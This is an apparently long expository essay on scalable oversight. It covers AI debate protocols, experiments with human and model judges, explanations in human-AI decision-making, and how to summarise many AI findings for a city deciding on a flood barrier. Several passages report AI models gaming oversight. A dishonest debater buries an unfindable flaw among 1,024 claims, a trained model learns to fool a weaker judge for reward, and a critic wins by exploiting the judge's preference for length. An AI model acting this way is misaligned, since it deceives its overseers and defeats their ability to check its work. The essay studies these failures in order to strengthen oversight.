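Language models could not yet debate well in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. A search program chose each move by trying thousands of continuations.

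| Pixels shown | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest debater a lot, because otherwise the liar could switch to whichever wrong digit fit the pixels already revealed. The lies that still worked were mostly about 8s and 9s. For example, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

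An honest selector would probably have done better choosing all six pixels alone than choosing only three of them, though the experiment didn't test this. But a real judge doesn't know which selector is honest, and having selectors oppose each other is meant to make up for that.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could trace Alice's lie to one switch because he always knew which half contained it. In 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* how a dishonest debater can take this advantage away.

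Suppose the embankment is unsound, but Alice has to argue that it is sound. She picks something nobody is sure about, such as whether some damp patches come from rain. She claims that they do, and that if they do, the embankment is sound. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false.) Alice can split each claim in the same way, using a new open question each time. After ten rounds, her case has 1,024 claims, and only one is false. Bob knows the case is wrong but can't say where. A judge who checked claims at random would have to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding the false one.

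An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a misleading one whose mistake the other debater can't find. If a proof has 1,000 steps and all of them must hold, a dishonest opponent can say that it contains a mistake he can't locate. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two apart, and thought they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples but no success rates, so it is unclear how often the trick would work.

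They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Many sound expert judgements, such as an experienced engineer's hunch about an embankment, may not come with either kind of argument.

### Writing everything out, or estimating the doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole case in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a bad step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing power, even if its opponent's is unlimited, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the case.

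People don't always agree about a step, so Alice has to predict how they would judge it. In one example, Alice is an AI system reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and she leaves out a study because she predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a sample of people judge the study, and Alice loses if their answers are too far from her prediction.

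Small errors in many such predictions could add up. The proof therefore assumes that if no prediction is off by more than a certain amount, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². The paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements even when *K* is 1, although researchers rarely try to minimise such numbers in proofs like this. A more basic limitation is that, for some correct answers, any argument a human could check may be too long to write out.

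Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the tree but has Bob give a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of finding the flaw. Alice then has to pick a claim whose probability is too high or too low, and they continue down that branch until a human judgement settles the last step. For the 1,024 claims, Bob can give each one a 1-in-1,024 chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can't reliably find a probability that is far off, and she gains almost nothing.

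The drawback is that Bob can also spread small doubts over a true case. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps, a 0.1% doubt about each could be enough to sink it. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. This means that if each supporting claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is small. For example, suppose the city goes by the majority of 101 tests:

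| Positive tests | Wrong results needed to overturn the conclusion | Cruxes | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 51 | 0 | 2 |
| 61 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 51 | 1 | 51 | 51 |

With 61 positive tests, the conclusion fails if 11 are wrong. If those 11 are chosen at random, each test has an 11-in-61 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 61/11, or about 5.5. By similar reasoning, *ρ* is at least the number of cruxes. Prover-estimator debate therefore works best when a conclusion has few cruxes and plenty of spare evidence. It works badly for a long mathematical proof in which every step is a crux, though a program such as Lean can check those steps if someone has formalised them.

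Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument, even when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the alternative is to let some false claims through. Their main theorem originally contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three of them found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether people can judge debates well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better in later experiments where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. But in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden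 text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. A judge who has no time to read 722 manuscripts may be in a similar position to one who cannot see the text.

For their own experiments, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each side in a debate had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

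| Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All the changes after debate were statistically significant except Claude Sonnet 4's. However, the result for individual people is less impressive than it looks, because those who read a debate started ten points below those who questioned an adviser and so had more room to improve. The percentages also imply a group of 92, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Other judges who read a debate and then answered a related question scored 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy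 either.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also favoured debate. People's accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single system. Language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves, so models are not always worse judges than people.

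In practice, a judge may also know a usually reliable AI system's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people in this position, which found that it is hard to give them useful help. More capable systems may be even harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

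Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge with one answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

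This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's length. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge.

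## Experiments on focused explanations and human decisions

A debate gives a judge two opposing cases, but most people who use AI to help them decide get only a prediction, perhaps with an explanation. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this simpler setup, mostly using tasks with a known right answer, such as spotting fake reviews. Few set out to test focused explanations, but many varied how much of a model people saw, what the explanation pointed to, or how easily people could check it.

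### What explanations add on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They measured differences between average scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores vary. People with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

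Two tasks from one of the experiments show how both can be true. The AI was equally accurate at each task, but the people were not:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times and would do better to always accept its answer. A city can't conclude from this that it should always accept an AI's answer about its flood barrier, because the choice also depends on whose losses count, and an AI's accuracy can't settle that.

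Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them. However, the analysis compared experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not. The two sets of experiments may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

A more direct test gives everyone the same prediction and only some people an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such comparisons from 27 articles on classification tasks. People with a prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people with the prediction alone (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is ten percentage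 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag graded the studies by how likely their methods were to bias the result. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The largest analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found and read 420 papers, from which they extracted 1,955 results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so they could have missed errors elsewhere. The averages resemble the earlier ones:

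| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| People with AI help, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | Not calculated |
| Adding an explanation | Not significant | Linked to larger gains over people alone | 0.09 |

The link between explanations and larger gains is new. It might mean that explanations from chatbots are more useful than older kinds, but this analysis also compares different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors one at a time, without adjusting for the number of tests, and treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

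The type of explanation seems to matter little on average. In Haag's analysis, explanations that showed how much each input counted added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies in which explanations highlighted the parts of an image a model had relied on, found that the results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and little on the explanation's design.

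The same type of explanation can help people in one setting and mislead them in another, which averages can hide. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two experiments in which the explanations included examples similar to the case at hand. In one, about predicting incomes, the examples made people more accurate when the AI was right. In the other, about trading stocks, people were more likely to accept a confident AI's mistake when they saw examples than when they saw other explanations. So an adviser has to know what makes an explanation useful for a particular task, rather than pick one type for every task.

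### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of shortening an explanation. In four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

Some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

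People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it counted every bathroom at full value. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The same happened in a second experiment, where the researchers divided all prices by ten to bring them closer to prices in the rest of the country. Using two features instead of eight had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake.

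This result casts doubt on the idea that people catch more errors if they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. Participants had also just guessed the model's prediction, and those who knew the formula guessed high, which may have raised their own estimates. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. The mayor could similarly write down her own view of the barrier before she reads the AI system's briefing.

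The fourth experiment tested a remedy. Some people saw a short warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. Their estimates moved further from the model's inflated price, and there was no longer a significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not.

This warning is the closest thing to a focused explanation in these four experiments. It gave people the one fact that should have changed their estimates and let them decide by how much. It worked better than the complete formula, which contained the cause of the mistake but didn't draw attention to it.

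The researchers had invented the apartments, so they knew what was wrong with the predictions, which a real adviser wouldn't know. They suggest training a second model to recognise unusual cases. The invented apartments also had no true price, so the experiment can't show whether some people corrected too much.

### Highlighting what people had missed

An adviser who doesn't know where the mistakes are could look instead for information that people tend to overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, do this with the human-complementary value, which they write as a difference:

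added value of *V* = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

Here *D* is a person's unaided decision, *V* is the new information, and *R* is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees only what is in the brackets. The reasoner treats the person's decision as evidence, so information that people already use fully adds nothing to the payoff.

Suppose half of all embankments are wet and half are dry, which anyone can see. An engineer always judges the dry ones correctly but can only guess about the wet ones, so she is right 75% of the time. Two models are also right 75% of the time:

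| Model | Dry embankments | Wet embankments | Best accuracy when combined with the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always right | Guesses | 75% |
| Second | Guesses | Always right | 100% |

The city should buy the second model, although an ordinary accuracy test would rate the two equally.

Guo and colleagues also calculate this value for single predictions and divide it among the inputs, as SHAP does with a prediction. This shows which inputs give the model information that people tend to miss. They tested the result on 421 people, who each priced twelve houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction.

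Guo and colleagues disguised two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the rating of the materials, by relabelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales so that people could not interpret them. One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. They added noise to the first model's data to make the two models about equally accurate.

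Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw a table showing how many dollars each fact had added to the price or taken off it, and a third group saw this table with highlights on the facts that gave the model the most information people lacked. For the model that used all six facts, people's estimates improved by these amounts:

| What people saw with the prediction | Fall in average error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
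|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| Table of SHAP values | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| The same table with highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The table alone had no effect, and the highlights added about one percentage point, or $2,000 on a $200,000 house. This supports the idea that an explanation should focus on what the particular reader lacks.

The experiment is weaker support for cutting explanations down, because people with highlights still saw the whole table. The researchers also disguised two of the facts so that the model had information people lacked, which is why they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. An AI system that advises a city may have no such advantage, or the city may not know where it has one.

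The results for the other model are less encouraging. With highlights, its users reduced their error by only 5.31 points. The average reduction across all three displays was 5.96, so if the groups were about equal in size, people without highlights must have reduced theirs by about 6.3 on average. The highlights therefore seem to have made this model less useful. Without highlights, the model that had more to add seems to have helped people slightly less than the other one.

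The experiment also had no group that saw random highlights. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlights produced most of the gain. The second model's poor result suggests that highlighting doesn't always help, but it doesn't show how much of the first model's gain came from choosing the right facts.

The same measure can show how much useful information people leave unused. Guo and colleagues applied it to data from an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal reasoner could get from all the information in the analysis. People's judgements contained about 15% of that value when unaided and about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions. So people may use less than half of the useful information they are shown.

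### When people check

People may leave information unused because checking it takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied overreliance, or accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a better answer. For example, if the right answer is worth $1 and the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the right answer is worth at most 20 cents of effort.

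In the first study, 340 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The path made no difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares across, the path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Checking whether a drawn path hits a wall takes much less work than solving a maze that large.

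Later studies varied the effort needed to check an explanation and the payment for a correct answer. A path written as "left, up, right, up" contains the same information as a drawn path but is harder to check. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, and when a correct answer earned them more.

These results help explain why explanations so often fail. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer may take about as long as reading the passage. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Mazes are an exception because a wrong path visibly crosses a wall.

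A crux may help for the same reason. If an AI system tells the mayor that the case for the barrier depends on an embankment being weak, she can send an inspector. She has no practical way to check an equally short explanation that the case depends on how a climate model represents clouds. An adviser could therefore rank considerations by how easy they are to check as well as by how much they affect the choice.

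Short explanations can also do harm if they are wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, classify things less accurately. It adds that such experiments can't show whether people misunderstood the model or trusted it too much. Either would be a problem for a mayor whose only information is three cruxes chosen by a machine.

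Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried several ways to do this, such as making people wait for the AI's advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If that is generally true, asking officials which briefing they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

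### Starting from the reader's own answer

Most explanations in these experiments justify the model's answer regardless of what the reader already thinks. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues instead used a system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later decisions without the AI, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate than with ordinary explanations.

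This is close to Lipton's idea that a good explanation cites the difference between two cases. Suppose the mayor opposes the barrier because she thinks the city rebuilt the upstream embankment ten years ago. If it didn't, telling her so may be enough. But the system first has to infer why she opposes the barrier, and if it gets the reason wrong, it will waste her time correcting a mistake she didn't make.

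In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed leaving out the recommendation. In his approach, "evaluative AI", a person names a possible answer and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The mayor might name embankment failure as a possibility, read the evidence on both sides, then name another possibility.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who received evidence for and against each possible answer made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, and relied less on the system when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

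This result is encouraging, but showing people both sides doesn't always produce it. In one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations that argued for both answers made people slightly less accurate at judging beer reviews. Evaluative AI also relies on the person to suggest the possibilities, so it won't expose an assumption that the mayor never thinks to question.

### Counterfactuals in experiments

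Counterfactual explanations are focused, in that they are short and name something the outcome depended on. Haag's analysis suggests they did not help people classify cases correctly, with an average effect of −0.02. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with 14 papers, put the effect at 0.17. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the earlier one disappeared as more studies were added.

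One reason not to dismiss counterfactuals on this evidence is that Haag grouped them with anchors, which are closer to sufficient reasons. The average therefore mixes explanations of what would change an answer with explanations of what keeps it the same.

The participants were also judging cases rather than trying to change them. Suppose a loan officer learns that a model would have approved an applicant with an income of $55,000. The officer then knows where the model's cutoff is, but not whether the applicant would repay. The applicant, however, can use the same information to plan what to do next.

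Counterfactuals seem to help when people can try again. Kuhl and colleagues tested this with a game in which players learn by trial and error what to feed aliens. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), players who were told what would have worked better in earlier rounds did better than players who received no explanation. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), players learned more from the smallest change that would have worked than from a larger change that better resembled typical cases.

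That supports searching for the nearest passing case, at least in a game about feeding aliens where every change is equally easy to make. For loan applicants, some changes are much harder than others, and a person who waits a year to reapply gets far fewer attempts than a player of the game. None of these experiments followed real applicants to see whether the advice got them a loan.

### Longer answers from language models

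In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with longer or shorter explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

This is a good reason to distrust long explanations, and it matches the debate experiment in which a model judge favoured a critic that wrote at length. But the participants were judging whether an answer was right, not choosing between options with different payoffs. A short explanation may protect people from false confidence and still leave out a fact they need. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to vary length and content separately, then score the decisions.

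### Who took part, and what they stood to lose

Most of the detailed evidence comes from people working online for small payments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid between $1 and $2.50, regardless of the prices people gave. Vasconcelos and colleagues usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, and Guo and colleagues paid $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 for their house-pricing task. Someone with a few dollars at stake may reasonably skip a check that a mayor would insist on for a $40 million barrier. The finding that higher pay reduced overreliance suggests that low stakes make people look more careless than they would be with more at stake.

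Experts may also respond differently. An experienced flood engineer might ignore a list of cruxes she already knows, or notice at once that an important one is missing. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. But the other participants included students and members of the public as well as professionals, so this result doesn't show that experts benefit more from explanations.

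Experiments also tend to use questions whose answers the researchers already have. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies, nearly all on classification or prediction, that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Such feedback can matter more than an explanation. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites an experiment in which SHAP and LIME made a model easier to interpret but didn't significantly improve people's performance. The researchers stressed the role of feedback on outcomes instead. A city gets almost no such feedback. It may wait thirty years for a severe flood, and even then it sees only what happened with the option it chose.

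None of these experiments gave some people the cruxes of a decision and others the full material, then compared the outcomes of their choices. Such an experiment would be easy to design. A few hundred officials could each spend half an hour on a decision about a fictional flood barrier, with either a one-page list of cruxes or the complete reports, and the researchers could score every choice against a known model of the river.

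Finding enough officials would be harder. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.09 in Haag's analysis, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 1,900 people in each group. With 200 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.28 or more. An experiment with a few hundred officials could therefore show whether focused explanations make a substantial difference, but not whether they make a small one.

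## Whether the explanation stays short as machine results multiply

People in the experiments judged one apartment, maze or review at a time. An AI system that studies a river for a city will keep producing findings for as long as someone pays for the computing power. If the number of cruxes grows at the same rate, the mayor will again have a list too long to read.

### Reasons to expect a short list

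A recommendation doesn't get longer as the evidence grows. Naming the best of *k* options takes at most log₂ *k* bits, rounded up. That is one bit for whether to build the barrier, 10 bits for picking one of 1,000 designs, and 20 for picking one of a million. But the mayor also needs something she can check, which a bare recommendation doesn't give her.

Evidence can also keep accumulating long after it has stopped mattering to the decision. Suppose the city has 100 findings as weak as the earlier rainfall survey, each of which could on its own move the probability of a flood from 0.3 to either 0.36 (an alarm) or 0.24 (an all-clear). Suppose also that 60 are alarms and that the findings are conditionally independent, which means that someone who already knew whether the flood was coming could not use one finding to predict another. The probability of a flood is then 0.96, far above the city's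 threshold of 0.4, and it would take twelve more all-clears in a row to bring it back below. Perfect information was worth $18 million to the city at the start and is now worth about $1.5 million, so later findings can add little.

Xavier Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, gives a more general argument. He models a person who could in principle consider thousands of variables, down to interest rates in Hungary, but who pays a mental cost for attending to each one. In a simple version, the ideal action is a weighted sum of the variables, and the person loses half the square of her distance from it. If the variables are uncorrelated and the cost rises in proportion to attention, the best share of attention to give variable *i* is

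attention = max(0, 1 − *κ*/*v*ᵢ)

where *κ* is the price of full attention to one variable, and *v*ᵢ is the variance that this variable adds to the ideal action. A variable that adds less than *κ* gets no attention at all.

Every variable on the list adds at least *κ*, so the number of variables can't exceed the total variance divided by *κ*. Suppose the city's engineers are choosing the height of a barrier, and all the possible findings together give the ideal height a variance of 1 square metre. If *κ* is 0.1 square metres, at most ten findings belong on the list, whether the AI system has produced fifty or five million. This is consistent with the health models discussed earlier, where one to three inputs accounted for nearly all the value.

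Gabaix means this to describe how people think, and people sometimes ignore things that matter. He cites research in which people reacted to a tax as if they had noticed only 35% of it.

### Findings that matter only together

The same 100 findings expose a weakness in the argument. Each is worth nothing by itself, like the rainfall survey, but two alarms bring the probability to about 0.425, which is enough to justify the barrier. The city would get two alarms from two findings about a quarter of the time, and would then save about $2.5 million by building, so the pair is worth about $0.63 million. Larger sets are worth much more:

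| Number of findings | Value of each one tested alone ($ million) | Value of all of them together ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | just under 18 |

An AI system that tested each finding separately would report none of them, even when the findings together were worth almost as much as knowing the future.

The bottom rows overstate the value of real research. Studies of one river reuse the same gauges and climate models, so the hundredth finding often repeats an earlier one. Chance variation in the weather also keeps the realistic ceiling near the earlier figure of $8.3 million. The values in a realistic table would level off sooner, but the table could still start with findings that each look worthless alone.

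Gabaix's simple rule of dropping each small item has a similar weakness when small effects are correlated, although his full model allows for correlation. If 100 findings each typically change the ideal height of the barrier by 1 centimetre, together they change it by about 10 centimetres when they are unrelated, but by a metre when they all change it in the same direction.

Economists have studied these effects since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that free information never has negative value, so unless it is useless, its marginal value must rise somewhere. Suppose a survey is equally likely to raise or lower the city's estimate of the probability of a flood by some amount. The survey is worth nothing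 to the city if that amount is below ten percentage points, and half a million dollars for every point above ten.

The result depends on what counts as a small amount of information. A survey with a 1% chance of revealing for certain whether the flood will come, and a 99% chance of revealing nothing, is worth $180,000. Doubling the chance doubles the value, so even the smallest such survey is worth something. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. The original proof also assumed finite numbers of possible facts and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* replaces that assumption with more general conditions. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity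 in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the information, not on what the decision-maker wants.

An AI system can safely test findings one at a time if each has a small chance of being decisive, but not if each is certain to shift the probability slightly.

It would help to know in advance which findings belong together. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements if, in every decision problem, having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it always makes the other less valuable. Many pairs are neither. For example, suppose a neighbouring town faces the same flood and the same loss, but can build its barrier for $30 million, so its threshold is 0.3. One rainfall finding is worth $3 million to the town, and two together only $3.17 million. The second finding is therefore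 nearly redundant for the town, while for the city each is useless without the other.

Testing groups of findings instead of single findings soon becomes impractical. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts form 260,281 pairs and more than 62 million groups of three, and a decision could depend on a group of four.

### Reporting a tally

The AI system can add up the findings instead of listing them, and report that 60 of the 100 are alarms, which puts the probability of a flood at 0.96. This is a good explanation, and it would be just as short for a million findings.

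Like the count of embankment tests, though, it is harder to check than to state. Building is justified only if at least 54 of the 60 alarms are right, so the mayor would have to confirm 54 of them to be certain. The decision would change only if at least seven were wrong.

She can check fewer alarms if she settles for less than certainty. If seven of the alarms are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of the seven about 95% of the time. With 600 alarms among 1,000 findings, 71 would have to be wrong to change the decision, and a random sample of 24 would give the same chance of including one. A spot check therefore takes hardly any more work as the findings multiply, which is probably the most favorable result for the proposal in any of these calculations.

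But the mayor, or someone working for her, has to be able to recognise a wrong finding, and that could take a week per finding if the findings are anything like the mathematics manuscripts. A spot check is also bad at catching a shared mistake. If all 600 alarms relied on the same faulty gauge, each might look fine. The mayor also needs to know that the system counted all the findings, including the all-clears.

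A few examples can't replace the tally. Even if only 40 of the 100 findings were alarms and the city clearly should not build the barrier, an adviser could truthfully show the mayor two alarms that would justify building it if she saw nothing else.

### Considerations that reverse the verdict

So far the evidence has grown while the options and payoffs stayed the same, but a new finding can also change what the decision is about. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares this to a hiker carefully working out her direction and how much water to carry, who then notices that her compass needle has come loose. He calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort rather than slightly adjust it.

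Suppose the city decides to build its barrier. A new study then finds that people feel safe behind barriers and build more houses there, so a flood that got over the top would do far more damage. That might be a reason not to build the barrier. But the city could ban new houses behind it, which would make the barrier attractive again. Someone then points out that the ban would cut the tax income needed for maintenance.

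Bostrom calls a sequence like this a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring great benefits, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to. Somebody will develop it anyway, though, and it had better be responsible people, which favors funding again. But those people are already ahead, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare. Then again, nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, which leaves more time. He continues for several more steps and sees no clear reason to think he has reached the last one.

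Each explanation is short, but a mayor who hears only the latest will not know that the verdict has already changed three times, which is a good reason to expect a fourth change. Bostrom suggests that people who keep encountering arguments that reverse the verdict should revise their estimates by less than the newest argument seems to justify. A focused explanation should therefore mention earlier reversals, even though the arguments behind them no longer determine the choice.

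Faster research could make reversals more frequent. If one finding in 10,000 reverses the verdict, a system that produces 100 findings a week will reverse it about every two years, and one that produces 10,000 a week will reverse it weekly. A city can't start and stop building a barrier every week. Bostrom advises against hasty actions that are hard to undo, which supports something like the city's phased plan.

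He also describes ideas that don't settle a decision by themselves but might form part of a crucial consideration once someone finds the other parts. These are like the single rainfall alarms, except that nobody knows yet what to combine them with. An AI system that discards whatever doesn't affect today's choice would discard these ideas too.

Bostrom thinks ladders mostly trouble people who are trying to do the most good for the whole future. Billions of people have pursued ordinary goals such as health and a successful career and learned from the results. Most people also don't value a billion years of life a million times more than a thousand years. A mayor trying to keep flood costs down for the next fifty years should meet fewer reversals than a foundation trying to improve the next million years. But Bostrom also suggests that people are finding so many crucial considerations because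 they only recently found good tools for exploring these questions. AI systems could be another such tool.

### When nobody can weigh the reasons

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates the remote effects that an adviser can ignore from those that pose a real problem. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. This changes which children some of them conceive, and everything those children go on to do. These effects don't cancel out, because if each is equally large and equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number.

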